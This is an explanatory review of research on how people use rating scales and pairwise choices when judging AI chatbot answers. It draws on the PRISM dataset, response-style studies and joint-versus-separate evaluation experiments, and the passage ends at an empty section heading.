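*What if fully agree doesn't mean the same thing across cultures?* (Harzing, 2017) describes a study of 26 countries in which people in Northern and Western Europe agreed with statements less readily than people in Southern Europe and most of Latin America. Respondents in Japan agreed least and used the middle of the scale most. In Malaysia, ethnic Chinese respondents generally fell between Malay respondents and those in China and Hong Kong, so a national average can hide different ways of using the scale within one country.

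Country averages can't show whether people differ in opinion or in how they use the scale. *Response Styles In Rating Scales* compares ratings from six European countries with outside evidence. Agreeable and extreme answers were more common in the Mediterranean countries than in the northwest, and the ratings didn't match national consumer statistics or what people reported doing. Response style therefore probably explains part of the difference between countries. However, Reynolds, Diamantopoulos and Simintiras (2006), in *The impact of response styles on the stability of cross-national comparisons*, found that national differences in style change with the form of the question, so a correction designed for agreement scales may be wrong for sliders.

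The best measurements of individual habits come from Benjamin, Cooper and colleagues (2023), in *Adjusting for Scale-Use Heterogeneity in Self-Reported Well-Being*. They asked 3,358 US crowdworkers to answer questions on a slider from 0 to 100. Some were calibration questions, designed to have the same true answer for everyone, such as how dark a grey circle is. The researchers found that they could describe each person's habits fairly well with two numbers:

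score = 60 + shift + stretch × (typical score − 60) + error

The typical score is what respondents would give on average. The shift measures how generously a person scores, and the stretch measures how widely they spread their scores around 60, the point that best separated shift from stretch in this sample. If the typical score is 80, a person with no shift gives 70 if their stretch is 0.5 and 90 if it is 1.5.

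Shifts, meaning how generously people score overall, had a standard deviation of about 8 points. Stretches, meaning how widely they spread their scores, fell between 0.4 and 1.6 for 95% of people, so one person may report a gap four times as large as another does for the same difference. When respondents answered again, typically seven weeks later, nearly 90% of the variation in stretch had persisted, but only about half of the variation in shift had. Stretch therefore looks like a lasting trait, while a person's shift depends partly on when they are asked.

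Demographic characteristics explained only 7% of the variation in shift and 14% of the variation in stretch, so age, income and education are weak predictors of how someone uses a slider. These figures come from a single online workforce, and one reviewer in The Unjournal's evaluation of the paper asked for more diverse and reliable samples.

### What PRISM's scores look like

Kirk and colleagues report that PRISM's scores bunch at 1, 50 and 100. 1 and 100 are the ends of the slider, and 50 is where it started, so some of the 50s may come from people who never moved it. Benjamin and colleagues prevented this by hiding the confirmation button until the respondent had moved the slider. PRISM's other scores are spread smoothly between these values, and most participants used a wide range of the scale to rate the opening answers.

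Later turns make it harder to measure a person's scoring habits. In these turns, participants compare two similar answers from a model they already liked. The scores are higher and closer together, so someone who held long conversations may seem to use the scale cautiously only because more of their scores come from later turns.

PRISM also contains some repeated answers, by chance. In 44 cases, one participant received identical answers to the same prompt, usually from two versions of one model, and scored them 5.8 points apart on average, with a median of 1. In 40 other cases, at least two people scored the same answer to the same prompt, and their highest and lowest scores were 35.4 points apart on average. Eight people who typed "hello" and received "Hello! How can I assist you today?" scored it from 21 to 100.

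People are unlikely to hold deep and conflicting values about that greeting, so scale use and differing standards probably explain much of the spread. But the comparison exaggerates how much scores vary between people relative to how much each person's own scores vary. Participants nearly always saw their identical answers side by side, which made it easy to score them alike. The range between people also grows with the number of people scoring. Generosity alone would not explain the gap. If it varied as much in PRISM as among Benjamin and colleagues' crowdworkers, it would make the scores of two people chosen at random differ by about 9 points on average.

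### Does scale use change PRISM's ranking of models?

To remove differences in scale use, Kirk and colleagues standardised the scores by subtracting each participant's mean and dividing by that participant's standard deviation, a measure of how spread out the scores are. They then compared the rankings of the 21 models before and after standardising with Kendall's tau, which is 1 for identical rankings and 0 for unrelated ones. Tau was 1.0, so standardising made almost no difference to the ranking.

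Other ways of combining the judgments, including several that turn scores into wins and losses, gave rankings with a tau of 0.8 to 1.0. A tau of 0.8 means that two rankings put 90% of model pairs in the same order. The rankings differed mostly in the middle of the table.

This supports using sliders to rank chatbots, but it doesn't show that people use sliders the same way. PRISM assigned models to prompts at random, and each model received about 1,430 ratings on average, so each was rated by a similar mix of generous and harsh scorers, whose habits largely cancelled out. Those habits wouldn't cancel out in a comparison between Japanese and Brazilian users, or when three people disagree about two answers.

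### Standardising Ana, Ben and Chandra

In one such dispute between Ana, Ben and Chandra, A won the vote but B had the higher mean score. The table shows how standardising the scores changes the gaps, with positive numbers favouring A.

| Treatment of the scores | Ana | Ben | Chandra | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw scores | +7 | +4 | −80 | B leads |
| Standardised on these two answers | +2 | +2 | −2 | A leads |
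| Standardised on all ratings, with standard deviations of 7, 4 and 40 | +1 | +1 | −2 | Tie |
| The same, but Chandra's standard deviation is 30 | +1 | +1 | −2.7 | B leads |

With only two scores per person, standardising always gives the preferred answer +1 and the other −1. This removes all information about strength of preference, so the result is again the two-to-one vote. With more ratings per person, standardising divides each gap by the standard deviation of that person's scores. Chandra's 80-point gap becomes only two standard deviations because Chandra's other scores also vary widely, and the outcome now depends on how widely they vary.

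PRISM participants gave up to 24 opening scores each, four in each of six conversations. If a person's scores follow a bell curve, 24 scores are enough to estimate their standard deviation to within about 15%, and about 200 are needed to get within 5%. Scores from the same conversation are related, so PRISM's 24 give a somewhat less precise estimate. An error of 15% in Chandra's figure could break the tie in either direction.

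More ratings would make the standard deviation more precise, but they wouldn't show why it is large or small. Chandra may push every slider to an end, in which case dividing by 40 is a fair correction. But if Chandra chose to talk about religion, abortion and family, and cared intensely about every answer, dividing by 40 removes a real difference in strength of feeling. Ben's scores may be close together because Ben is cautious, or because Ben asked about recipes and found all the replies acceptable. In the second case, standardising exaggerates a trivial preference.

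Kirk and colleagues describe a similar problem with average scores. A participant who scores everything low may be a harsh rater, or may belong to a community that all the models serve badly. Subtracting each participant's mean score would hide the complaint in the second case, and the researchers say their data can't separate the two explanations. Collecting scores on a wide range of topics would help somewhat. If Chandra's scores also swing from 10 to 90 on packing lists and spelling questions, habit becomes the more plausible explanation.

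### Anchoring vignettes

A better way to separate how people use a scale from what they think is to have everyone rate some of the same things. In the anchoring-vignette method, respondents rate their own lives and the lives of imaginary people described in short vignettes. If two respondents give the same vignette a 40 and a 60, the researcher assumes they use the scale differently and adjusts their other answers to correct for it.

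Benjamin and colleagues set out two assumptions on which the method rests. The first, response consistency, is that people use the scale in the same way for the vignettes as for themselves. The second, vignette equivalence, is that everyone understands a vignette as describing the same situation, apart from random error. The economist Angus Deaton has questioned whether vignette ratings are comparable between people. Respondents may fill in missing details from their own lives or be unable to imagine a life very different from theirs.

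For AI answers, the equivalent would be a set of reference answers that every rater scores. Suppose Ana, Ben and Chandra each score a correct and a badly wrong reply to a question about boiling an egg. The average rater gives these replies 70 and 30, a gap of 40. Ana and Ben both give 64 and 48, a gap of 16. Dividing that by the average gap of 40 gives each of them a stretch of 0.4. Chandra gives 82 and 18, a gap of 64 and a stretch of 1.6. Dividing each person's original gap between A and B by their stretch turns Ana's 7 points into 17.5, Ben's 4 into 10 and Chandra's 80 into 50. B still has the higher mean, but by 7.5 points instead of 23.

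Those stretches mark the ends of the range that covers 95% of Benjamin and colleagues' respondents. If people stretch scales about as much when they rate AI answers, ordinary differences in habit are not enough to explain away Chandra's aversion to A. The standard deviations of 4 and 40 implied that Chandra stretches the scale ten times as much as Ben, which is much less plausible.

Choosing reference answers involves a trade-off. Raters probably all see a reply about eggs the same way, which satisfies vignette equivalence, but they may use the scale differently for replies about God. A reference answer about religion would be closer to the subject but useless for calibration, because raters disagree about how good it is. Benjamin and colleagues estimate that about three fifths of the variation in scale use carries over from one kind of question to another, so correcting with neutral reference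 answers would remove much of the problem but leave a substantial part.

Correcting each person's scores would also take many reference answers. With 18 calibration questions per person, measurement error made up about half of the variation in the estimates of how much each person stretches the scale. Benjamin and colleagues therefore advise against correcting individuals' scores, and instead correct averages and correlations for whole groups. That might be enough for a developer who wants to compare groups of users, but not for one who wants to give each user a personal reward model.

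Neither PRISM nor Community Alignment can support this kind of correction, because neither has many people scoring the same answers.

### How many steps can people use?

Preference datasets use anything from two options to a slider with a hundred positions. Psychologists have traditionally recommended five or seven steps, arguing that people can't reliably make finer distinctions. Benjamin and colleagues cite evidence that scales with more than five options perform about equally well on several measures of validity. People feel that finer scales let them express themselves better, but find them slower and harder to use.

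How much a finer scale helps depends on how consistent the raters are. In Benjamin and colleagues' survey, the random errors in a single score had a combined standard deviation of about 18 points. Rounding those scores to five equal steps would lose very little precision. It adds an error of about 6 points, but independent errors combine as the square root of the sum of their squares, so the total rises only to about 19.

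People are more precise when they score answers side by side. PRISM's repeated scores for identical answers differ by 5.8 points on average, which implies an error of roughly 5 points per score. Rounding to five steps would raise the total error by about half, to nearly 8 points. A slider is therefore most useful for comparing answers on the same screen, especially in PRISM's later turns, where a five-step scale would turn many small differences into ties. This estimate probably favours sliders somewhat, because people who notice that two answers are identical can set both sliders to the same position.

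Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge*, asked 12 graduate students to score the same 150 items from 0 to 5, from 0 to 10 and from 0 to 100. The panel's average score was highly reliable on all three scales, but an average of 12 people can be reliable even when each person is not. If a single rater had a reliability of 0.4, where 1 is perfect, the average of 12 such raters would reach 0.89. The students could also use fractions, so the experiment tested the range of numbers more than the number of steps.

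Adding points to a rating scale doesn't remove response styles. Harzing reports that moving from five to seven points reduced extreme and middle responding but did little about differences in how readily people agree. Asking people to rank the options removed all of these styles, largely because everyone who ranks four answers uses each place exactly once. However, ranking doesn't record how strongly people prefer one answer to another.

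Describing each number in words may help people use more of the scale. In a survey on satisfaction with city life, *What can be learned from satisfaction assessments?* (2020) added a short description to every number, such as "Its been okay I can't complain" for a 6. The answers then spread more evenly across the scale. That doesn't prove they became more comparable, since people can disagree about what "okay" means.

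### Can strength be compared between people at all?

Sceptics say that calibration can't settle how Chandra's feelings compare with Ana's. Reference answers can show that the two use numbers differently, but if everything Chandra felt were ten times as intense, Chandra could still make the same choices and give the same scores. Kirk and colleagues acknowledge what they call the economist's view, that it is foolish to rely too heavily on scores instead of rankings when comparing people. Benjamin and colleagues call their corrected figures "common-scale" well-being rather than "true" well-being, because "true" would imply a moral judgment that the data can't support.

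One reason to compare scores between people is that ratings do track something real. Kaiser and Lepinteur (2025), in *Measuring the Unmeasurable?*, cite research in which people's reported satisfaction with their jobs, housing and health predicted whether they later quit, and the relationship was nearly linear. A second, practical reason seems stronger, which is that a developer who trains one model for many people has to weigh their preferences against each other somehow. Counting votes gives every preference the same weight, however mild, and standardising assumes that everyone's feelings vary by the same amount. Neither approach is obviously safer than assuming that a score means the same thing for everyone.

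Anyone who averages raw scores assumes that the steps are equal, so that moving from 10 to 20 means as much as moving from 80 to 90. Kaiser and Lepinteur tested this by asking people in the United Kingdom and the United States to space out the numbers 0 to 10 as they had understood them when rating their life satisfaction. On an index where 0 means perfectly even spacing and 1 means a single step covers the whole scale, the average was 0.17. Random spacing would give about 0.3, so people's spacing was more even than chance would produce.

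Small departures from even spacing can still matter. Kaiser and Lepinteur reanalysed 73 economics papers on well-being and found that plausible unevenness could reverse the direction of about 25% of the results. About 60% could be reversed if the scores conveyed only order. Comparisons of size, such as how much income would make up for losing a job, were more sensitive to unevenness than the direction of an effect. By the same reasoning, Chandra's scores are decent evidence of a strong preference for B, but poor evidence that it is seven times as strong as Ana's and Ben's preferences for A combined.

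The averages also depend on who stretches the scale. Generosity cancels out when each person scores both answers, but stretch does not. If the average stretch is 1, then

average reported gap = average gap on a common scale + covariance of stretch and gap

The covariance is zero if people who spread their scores widely have the same tastes, on average, as everyone else. In a large group, their scores then add noise without favouring either answer. If these people are more likely to be secular, their wider spread gives B an advantage.

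Finally, a developer who uses the average to choose between answers has to make the moral judgment that a point counts equally whoever gives it. Kirk and colleagues made these assumptions when they estimated how well different models would serve groups of people in the United States and the United Kingdom. They reached similar conclusions when they repeated the analysis using only how often people chose each model. Even so, they write that it might have been better to make participants rank the answers, to collect both ratings and rankings, or to ask what people would pay.

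## Why do scores and choices about the same answers often disagree?

Researchers often turn scores into choices by assuming that a person would have picked the answer they scored higher. Kirk and colleagues converted PRISM's scores into wins and losses this way. *Peering Through Preferences* (Bansal, Dang and Grover, 2023) tested the assumption by collecting scores and choices independently for the same answers, and reported that the two disagreed about 60% of the time.

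The answers came from Alpaca-7B, a small language model. For 500 pairs of answers, some crowdworkers scored each answer on its own from 1 to 7, while others saw both answers and picked the better one or marked them as equal. Both groups were told to consider accuracy, coherence and harmlessness, and to use their own judgment. Four people judged each item. The researchers combined three of these judgments by rounding the mean score to a whole number or taking the majority choice. They then checked whether the higher-scoring answer was also the chosen one.

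### What makes up the 60%

| Scores favour | Choice: equal | Choice: answer 1 | Choice: answer 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 13.3% | 12.4% | 15.1% |
| Answer 1 | 8.2% | 13.1% | 7.8% |
| Answer 2 | 9.3% | 6.4% | 14.2% |

The two formats agree in 40.6% of pairs and conflict in the other 59.4%. The paper's introduction gives the conflict rate for people as 58%, but its tables show that this is the rate for GPT-3.5, an AI model that judged 42,000 pairs in both formats. The breakdown below is recalculated from the table and does not appear in the paper.

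In 45.0% of pairs, one format produced a tie and the other a winner. Only 14.2% were reversals, in which the scores favoured one answer and the choice favoured the other. When both formats produced a winner, they agreed 66% of the time, compared with 50% expected by chance. The headline disagreement rate therefore counts a tie against a narrow win the same as a reversal.

Even so, agreement is poor. If the scores and choices were unrelated but kept the same overall proportions, they would match in about 33% of pairs. Kappa, which corrects for chance matches, is about 0.11.

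Scores produced ties in 41% of pairs and choices in 31%, and the design of the study probably created many of the ties. Scores of 5, 5 and 6 average higher than scores of 4, 5 and 5, but both averages round to 5. About 80% of scores were above the midpoint, and people often gave the maximum of 7, which leaves no room to show that one excellent answer is better than another. The choosers' form also labelled the tie option "Use Sparingly", but scorers saw no such warning.

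Results from AI judges show how much ties can matter. In *PersEvalBench* (2026), five AI models judged 403 pairs in which only one answer used a user's history appropriately. When the models scored each answer alone from 1 to 5, the right answer scored higher in 63.0% of cases, tied in 35.9%, and scored lower in about 1%. When they compared the two answers directly, they picked the right one 89.0% of the time and the wrong one about 11%. Making them choose turned most of the ties into correct picks but also produced more outright errors.

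### Different people gave the scores and the choices

According to an appendix to the study by Bansal and colleagues, 13 people scored the answers and 13 others chose between them. The 60% therefore includes ordinary disagreement between people as well as any effect of the format. Later researchers have sometimes missed this. For example, *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (Zhao, Lin and colleagues, 2026) cites the result as if the same annotators had used both formats.

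For the same 500 pairs, Bansal and colleagues compared a fourth chooser with the majority of the other three, giving half a point when only one side said "equal". Agreement was 62.7%. By the same rule, agreement between scores and choices was 63.1% (40.6 + 45.0/2), so choosers agreed with scorers about as well as with another chooser. The comparison is rough, because a panel of three is steadier than one person, and two panels of choosers would probably have agreed more often. But it suggests that the format causes much less of the conflict than the headline figure implies.

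Some people score more generously than others, which may also have contributed. In the paper's worked examples, different people seem to have scored the two answers in a pair. If a generous person scores one answer and a harsh person scores the other, the first can get the higher score even if both people would have chosen the second.

### When the same people use both formats

For *Sources of Disagreement in Data for LLM Instruction Tuning*, a CoMeDi workshop paper, Dsouza and Kovatchev (2025) recruited 33 graduate students to judge 720 pairs of answers from an Anthropic dataset, half about helpfulness and half about harmlessness. Each student scored single answers from 1 to 5 and, at a different time, chose between the same answers in pairs, with "none" as an option. Two students judged each pair, so the researchers could compare disagreement between formats with disagreement between people.

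| Comparison | Same verdict | Outright reversal | Weighted kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| One person's scores and choices | 60% | 12% | 0.50 |
| Two people's scores | 54% | 14% | 0.38 |
| Two people's choices | 59% | 19% | 0.40 |

In Dsouza and Kovatchev's study, students agreed with themselves across formats slightly more than they agreed with each other within a format, so the judgments depended on the student at least as much as on the format. Dsouza and Kovatchev write that agreement was weaker between formats than within them, but this holds only after they remove the items on which the two students disagreed most, and removing those items is bound to raise agreement within each format.

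Some of the remaining conflict would probably occur even if people used the same format twice. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, people who repeated a pairwise choice preferred the same answer in only 68.0% of 75 comparisons. The rate was 73.9% when they had first called the answer "much better" and 58.6% when they had called it "slightly better". They were judging how well a chatbot used its memory of them, so the figure is only a rough baseline for other tasks.

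More troublingly, only about a quarter of the items on which the two students disagreed greatly were the same in both formats. A researcher looking for prompts on which people's values differ might therefore find one set with scores and another with choices. But with two judges per item, a single slip can make an item look contested, so the overlap might have been low even if the students had repeated the same format.

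### Seeing the alternative

The scorers in both studies saw one answer at a time, while the choosers saw two. Conflicts between scores and choices could therefore come from the type of judgment people made or from the number of answers they saw at once.

Bansal and colleagues tried to separate these causes by collecting scores from 1 to 7 for two answers shown side by side. In 58% of 500 comparisons, the preference implied by these scores was inconsistent with the one implied by scoring each answer alone. Both conditions used the same scale, so the scale can't explain the conflict. The researchers suggest that people attend to different qualities when they can see an alternative.

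This is weak supporting evidence. The paper does not report who gave the side-by-side scores or how many of the conflicts were ties. It also lacks a control in which new raters scored each answer alone a second time. People agreed so little elsewhere in the study that this control might also have produced a high figure.

In *Preference Reversals Between Joint and Separate Evaluations of Options*, Hsee, Loewenstein and colleagues (1999) distinguish the evaluation scale (the kind of response people give) from the evaluation mode (whether they see the options together or one at a time). They call these two modes joint and separate evaluation. A choice between two answers requires joint evaluation, but people can give scores in either mode.

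In one of the reviewed experiments, students at the University of Illinois at Chicago said what salary they would pay a programmer to work in a computer language called KY. Some students saw two candidates, and others saw only one of them.

| Candidate | KY programs written | Grade average, out of 5 | Salary when seen together | Salary when seen alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More experienced | 70 | 3.0 | $33,200 | $26,800 |
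| Better grades | 10 | 4.9 | $31,200 | $32,700 |

Everyone gave a salary, so the reversal must come from whether the candidates were judged together or separately. The students knew that 4.9 was an excellent grade average but had little idea whether 70 programs was a lot. Seeing 70 next to 10 made the difference in experience obvious. Hsee (1996), in *The Evaluability Hypothesis*, concludes that a quality that is hard to judge alone has more influence when options are compared. The preference for the experienced candidate in joint evaluation was small enough to be chance (p = 0.1), but the preference for better grades in separate evaluation and the shift between the two modes were both clear.

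A second experiment tested the explanation by making the hard-to-judge quality easier to judge. Students priced two CD players, one with better sound and one that held more discs. Students who saw the players side by side offered $228 for better sound and $204 for more discs, but those who saw only one player offered $212 for better sound and $256 for more discs. Other students were also told the usual range of the sound-distortion figure. They offered more for better sound both side by side ($222 versus $186) and separately ($222 versus $177). The range gave them something to compare the figure with, even when they saw only one player. Example answers in a scoring guide might give people who score AI answers one at a time a similar basis for comparison.

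The effect can even make people value a smaller offer more than a larger one. Hsee (1998) found that people judged a dinner set of 24 intact pieces more favourably than a set with 31 intact pieces and a few broken ones, but only when they saw each set alone. Vonasch, Hung and colleagues (2023), in *"Less Is Better" in Separate Evaluations Versus "More Is Better" in Joint Evaluations*, repeated experiments from that paper with 403 people. The results held up when people saw each option alone, with effects of 0.99, 0.32 and 0.76 standard deviations, compared with 0.70, 0.74 and 0.97 in the originals. There was weaker support for the opposite preference when people saw both options together, according to SIPS's *Interpreting studies where the main finding replicates but not the control condition* (2025), a conference talk about the replication.

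### Separating the screen from the response

*Enhancing Human Evaluation in Machine Translation with Comparative Judgment* (Song, Riley and colleagues, 2025) comes closest to measuring both causes in the same people. The researchers asked professional translators to evaluate the same translations in three ways: marking the errors in one translation at a time, marking the errors in two translations side by side, and picking the better of two without marking errors. The same three translators judged each translation in all three ways, and the researchers converted the marked errors into scores.

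| What changed between the two methods | Same verdict on which translation was better |
|---|---|
| Only whether the alternative was visible | 63.5% |
| Only the response (marking errors or choosing) | 62.8% |
| Both | 55.4% |

Changing both lowered agreement by about 8 percentage points compared with changing one, which suggests that each contributes a similar amount. The translators marked errors in single translations in 2023 and did the side-by-side tasks in 2024, so the year's gap may explain some of the difference. No method was repeated, so it is also unclear how much of the conflict was ordinary inconsistency.

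Ties were rarest, at about 7%, when the translators saw one translation at a time. The rate was 12 to 17% when they marked errors side by side and 16 to 19% when they chose between two translations. Bansal and colleagues found the opposite. The number of ties depends heavily on how fine a difference people can record, because totals built from many marked errors are rarely equal for two translations, while two whole-number scores from 1 to 7 often are.

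AI judges also behave differently when they can see an alternative. In *MENLO* (2025), they scored answers more reliably when they saw two together, using the same five-point rubric. *Beyond Prompts* (2026) found that AI judges generally ranked translations better when they saw them side by side. These results show that a second answer gives AI judges useful information, but they can't show that people use it in the same way.

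Zhao and colleagues had 15 experts score 150 Chinese paintings and then, after two days' rest, compare the same paintings in pairs. The experts agreed with each other more when comparing, and agreement rose most for overall quality and artistic conception and least for colour. This fits Hsee's explanation if artistic conception is harder to judge alone than colour is, though the researchers did not measure that directly. They also did not report how often an expert chose the painting they had scored lower.

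### What comparison brings out in AI answers

Hsee's explanation suggests that people scoring an answer by itself will rely on faults they can recognize without a comparison, such as a failure to follow an instruction. This fits well with an example from Bansal and colleagues, in which the instruction asked for a fill-in-the-blank question of 15 to 30 words about two people and the word "peeling". Neither answer contained a blank. One was short and plain, and the other was a rambling story that gave away the solution.

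People who saw one answer alone checked it against the rules. They gave the plain answer 4, 4 and 5, and the story 2, 1 and 2. But two of the three people who saw both preferred the story, one because the plain answer was "kind of boring in comparison". Dullness may be easier to notice next to something livelier, while broken rules seem less important when both answers break them. The paper's abstract describes another case in which the denser answer got the higher score but the more accurate one won the comparison, so no simple rule predicts which quality each format favours.

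Whether Ana, Ben and Chandra score answers separately or compare them could change whose preferences the data record. Ana prefers answer A because it is shorter than B, but if she saw each answer alone, both might seem a reasonable length and get the same score. Ben, seeing B alone, might not notice that it leaves out faith. Chandra doesn't need to see B to feel that A imposes religion. Separate scores might therefore record Chandra's objection but miss Ana's and Ben's preferences, even though nobody's values had changed.

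A comparison isn't automatically the better test. *Pairwise or Pointwise?* (2025) warns that comparing answers can exaggerate small differences in tone or style, based on experiments with AI judges. Chatbot users also usually see only one answer. Chicago Booth's *Weighing the Options* describes a similar mismatch in politics, where voters compare candidates before an election but judge the winner alone afterwards. PRISM and Community Alignment both show people several answers together, so their data can't show how people would have reacted to a single answer. Because people saw PRISM's first-turn answers on the same screen, their scores for those answers may also match choices better than Bansal and colleagues' separate scores did.

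When a person's scores and choices disagree, it may not be possible to tell which shows their true preference. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) argues that people often form a preference when asked for one, based on whatever considerations are prominent at that moment. It notes that psychologists have known since 1971 that people may choose one option and rate another higher. On this view, a person whose scores and choices conflict may have a real but weak preference, or no settled preference. Repeating both questions would help to show whether the conflict is a stable effect of how the question is asked or the result of random answers.

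### Can the judging format change which model looks better?

Bansal and colleagues also asked whether a model looks better when people judge it in the format it was trained on, scores or choices. They had too few human judgments for training, so they used GPT-3.5's scores to train one reward model and its choices to train another. Alpaca wrote 64 answers to each of 553 new instructions, and each reward model selected the answer it scored highest. People compared the selected answers with those of DaVinci-003, an older OpenAI model, either by choosing between them or by scoring each one alone, with a tie counted as half a win.

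When people chose between answers, Alpaca's ordinary answers won 33.9% of the time, those selected by the score-trained reward model won 39.2%, and those selected by the choice-trained one won 45.1%. When people scored the answers, those selected by the score-trained reward model gained 5.0 points over ordinary answers, and those selected by the choice-trained one gained 4.3.

Bansal and colleagues conclude that each judging format favours the model trained on the same format. The human results support a weaker claim, that scoring removed the choice-trained model's advantage without clearly reversing it. With 553 instructions, a single win rate has a margin of error of about 4 points, so a difference of 0.7 points means very little. Ties may explain part of the lost advantage, since each counts as half a win and pulls the win rates towards 50%.

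The reversal is clearer when GPT-3.5 is the judge. The table shows win rates against DaVinci-003 from a version of the experiment with smaller reward models.

| GPT-3.5 judged by | Trained on scores | Trained on scores converted to choices | Trained on choices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scoring | 47.7% | 46% | 42.0% |
| Choosing | 43.9% | 45% | 47.3% |

The middle column tests whether the training formula caused the pattern. Scores and choices normally require different formulas, so the researchers converted the scores into choices and used the same formula for both. The pattern remained, which suggests that it comes from the judgments themselves. However, GPT-3.5 supplied both the training data and the verdicts, so a reward model trained on either kind of feedback should be good at finding answers that GPT-3.5 favors when it judges in the same way. The experiment is fairly good evidence that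 GPT-3.5's scores and choices reward different things, but much weaker evidence that people's do.

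## What do ratings of separate attributes show about why people disagree?

An overall score doesn't show how a person arrived at it. A simple model of the score is a weighted sum, in which the person rates the answer on each quality, multiplies each rating by how much they care about that quality, and adds up the results. In this model, two people can disagree because they rate the answer's qualities differently or because they care about those qualities to different degrees.

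Suppose Ben and Ana score a long answer to a question about back pain, and only factuality and brevity matter to them. If w is the weight a person puts on factuality, then

score = w × factuality + (1 − w) × brevity

Ben rates the answer 72 and Ana rates it 48. The table shows how Ben reached his score and two ways Ana could have reached hers.

| Rater | Factuality | Brevity | Weight on factuality | Weight on brevity | Score |
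|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ben | 80 | 40 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 72 |
| Ana, if she cares more about brevity | 80 | 40 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 48 |
| Ana, if she finds the answer less factual | 50 | 40 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 48 |

Nobody can tell from the 48 which row is right, but the remedy depends on which one is. Ana needs a shorter answer if she cares most about brevity. That would hardly help if she doubts the facts, though a source for each claim might.

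Attribute ratings distinguish the two cases. If Ana gives an overall score of 48 and rates factuality at 80 and brevity at 40, her weight on factuality must be (48 − 40)/(80 − 40) = 0.2. If she rates factuality at 50 instead, it must be 0.8. Asking her how much each attribute matters provides a check, because her ratings multiplied by her stated weights should add up to roughly her overall score. If they don't, the list probably lacks an attribute she cares about, or she is wrong about her own priorities.

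To work out how a person weighs more than two qualities, researchers need that person's ratings of several answers, and errors in the ratings make this difficult. In *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards*, Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026) estimated how much individual PRISM participants rewarded features such as length and lists. They found differences between people across the whole dataset, but the typical participant had only six conversations. When they split each person's conversations at random, the estimates from the two halves had an average correlation of only 0.02. Asking people what matters to them is much easier, although they may not know.

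The weighted sum is a simplification that implies enough brevity can make up for a dangerous error, which most people would reject. It also assumes that everyone understands the qualities the same way. Itzhak, Stanovsky and colleagues (2026) point out in *From Feelings to Metrics* that people can interpret similar criteria differently. Ben might take "factual" to mean free of false statements, while Ana takes it to mean full of facts. Their ratings would then differ even if they agreed about every sentence in the answer.

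### What PRISM's participants said mattered

PRISM's three sets of attribute ratings (general importance, reason for the choice, and performance of the chosen answer) share seven attributes. The averages below come from Chen and colleagues' analysis of 1,396 participants.

| Attribute | Stated importance (standard deviation) | Importance as a reason | Performance of the chosen answer |
|---|---|---|---|
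| Helpfulness | 89.6 (14.3) | 82.6 | 81.6 |
| Factuality | 88.7 (16.2) | 79.4 | 79.2 |
| Fluency | 86.8 (16.2) | 82.6 | 84.4 |
| Safety | 80.5 (25.1) | 72.1 | 85.1 |
| Diversity of viewpoints | 76.0 (19.8) | 66.0 | 68.8 |
| Creativity | 69.8 (22.2) | 62.1 | 63.7 |
| Fit with the person's values | 54.2 (26.3) | 67.0 | 74.2 |

In the full sample, Kirk and colleagues report mean ratings of 86 to 89 for factuality, fluency and helpfulness, with small standard deviations. Participants disagreed much more about whether an AI model should reflect their own values. Those ratings had a mean of 54 and a standard deviation of 26, and roughly followed a bell curve instead of forming two clusters. Safety ratings varied almost as widely, but their mean was much higher.

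Some of this spread may come from how people use the rating scale. Thirty-seven participants rated all seven attributes the same. To reduce this problem, Chen and colleagues standardised each person's ratings, which leaves only their relative priorities.

Fit with values is the only attribute that people rated higher as a reason for a choice than as a general priority. One likely cause is that participants marked values as not applicable in 21% of conversations on free topics, so the average leaves out many conversations where values were irrelevant. PRISM also steered two thirds of its conversations towards values or controversy, where a person who cares little about values in a chatbot may still want an answer they find acceptable.

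### Why stated importance is a poor guide to reasons

Kirk and colleagues averaged each participant's performance and reason ratings over all their conversations, then compared them with each other and with the importance participants had stated beforehand. Performance and reason ratings for the same attribute were strongly correlated, except for safety. Both were only weakly correlated with stated importance.

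The weak link between importance and performance is not surprising, because the weighted sum uses separate quantities for how much someone cares about factuality and how factual an answer is. A person who cares a great deal about factuality may also judge it harshly. The weak link between stated importance and reasons is more puzzling, because people say what matters to them in both cases.

However, a quality can decide a choice only if the answers differ on it. Its contribution is the weight the person gives it multiplied by the gap between the answers' ratings. Suppose Ben gives factuality a weight of 0.8 and brevity a weight of 0.2. He rates two answers 80 for factuality, but for brevity he rates the first 40 and the second 90. Factuality contributes 0.8 × 0 = 0 and brevity contributes 0.2 × 50 = 10. Ben could truthfully say that factuality matters most to him and that he chose the second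 answer because it was shorter. This may also explain why safety is an exception. The chosen answers got their highest average rating for safety, but if the rejected answers were usually safe too, safety rarely decided the choice.

Consumer researchers have found the same problem with products. In *The Validity of Attribute-Importance Measurement*, Ittersum, Pennings and colleagues reviewed the ten most common ways of measuring how important an attribute is and found that they lacked validity, partly because importance has several dimensions and different methods measure different ones. *Range and Number-of-Levels Effects in Derived and Stated Measures of Attribute Importance* compared five measures, including people's own ratings, and found that all five changed with how widely the attribute varied among the options.

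Kirk and colleagues offer other explanations. People may find it hard to describe their preferences in the abstract, or may say what they think researchers want to hear. They may care about safety but find none of the answers safe, or may never raise a topic where safety matters. A participant might also value safety in general but enjoy provoking a model during an experiment.

Chen and colleagues tested whether people who prioritize an attribute also reward it when they score answers. They first measured each attribute with a feature of the text, such as the density of numbers and capitalized words for factuality. Ranking an attribute one standard deviation higher added only 0.09 points to the effect of its text feature, an increase that could easily be due to chance. They then replaced the text features with the average performance rating that other participants had given the model that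 wrote the answer. The effect rose to 0.93 points, and it disappeared when the researchers matched each priority with the wrong attribute.

Stated importance therefore has some connection with what people reward, but the first test did not detect it because most of the text features were poor substitutes for participants' judgments. The density of numbers and capitalized words, for example, had almost no relationship with how factual participants found an answer. But even 0.93 points is a small effect on a 100-point scale. Stated importance also did not improve predictions of which of two answers a participant would score higher, so a developer who asks users for their priorities in these terms would probably learn little about their next choice.

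### Who finds an answer toxic?

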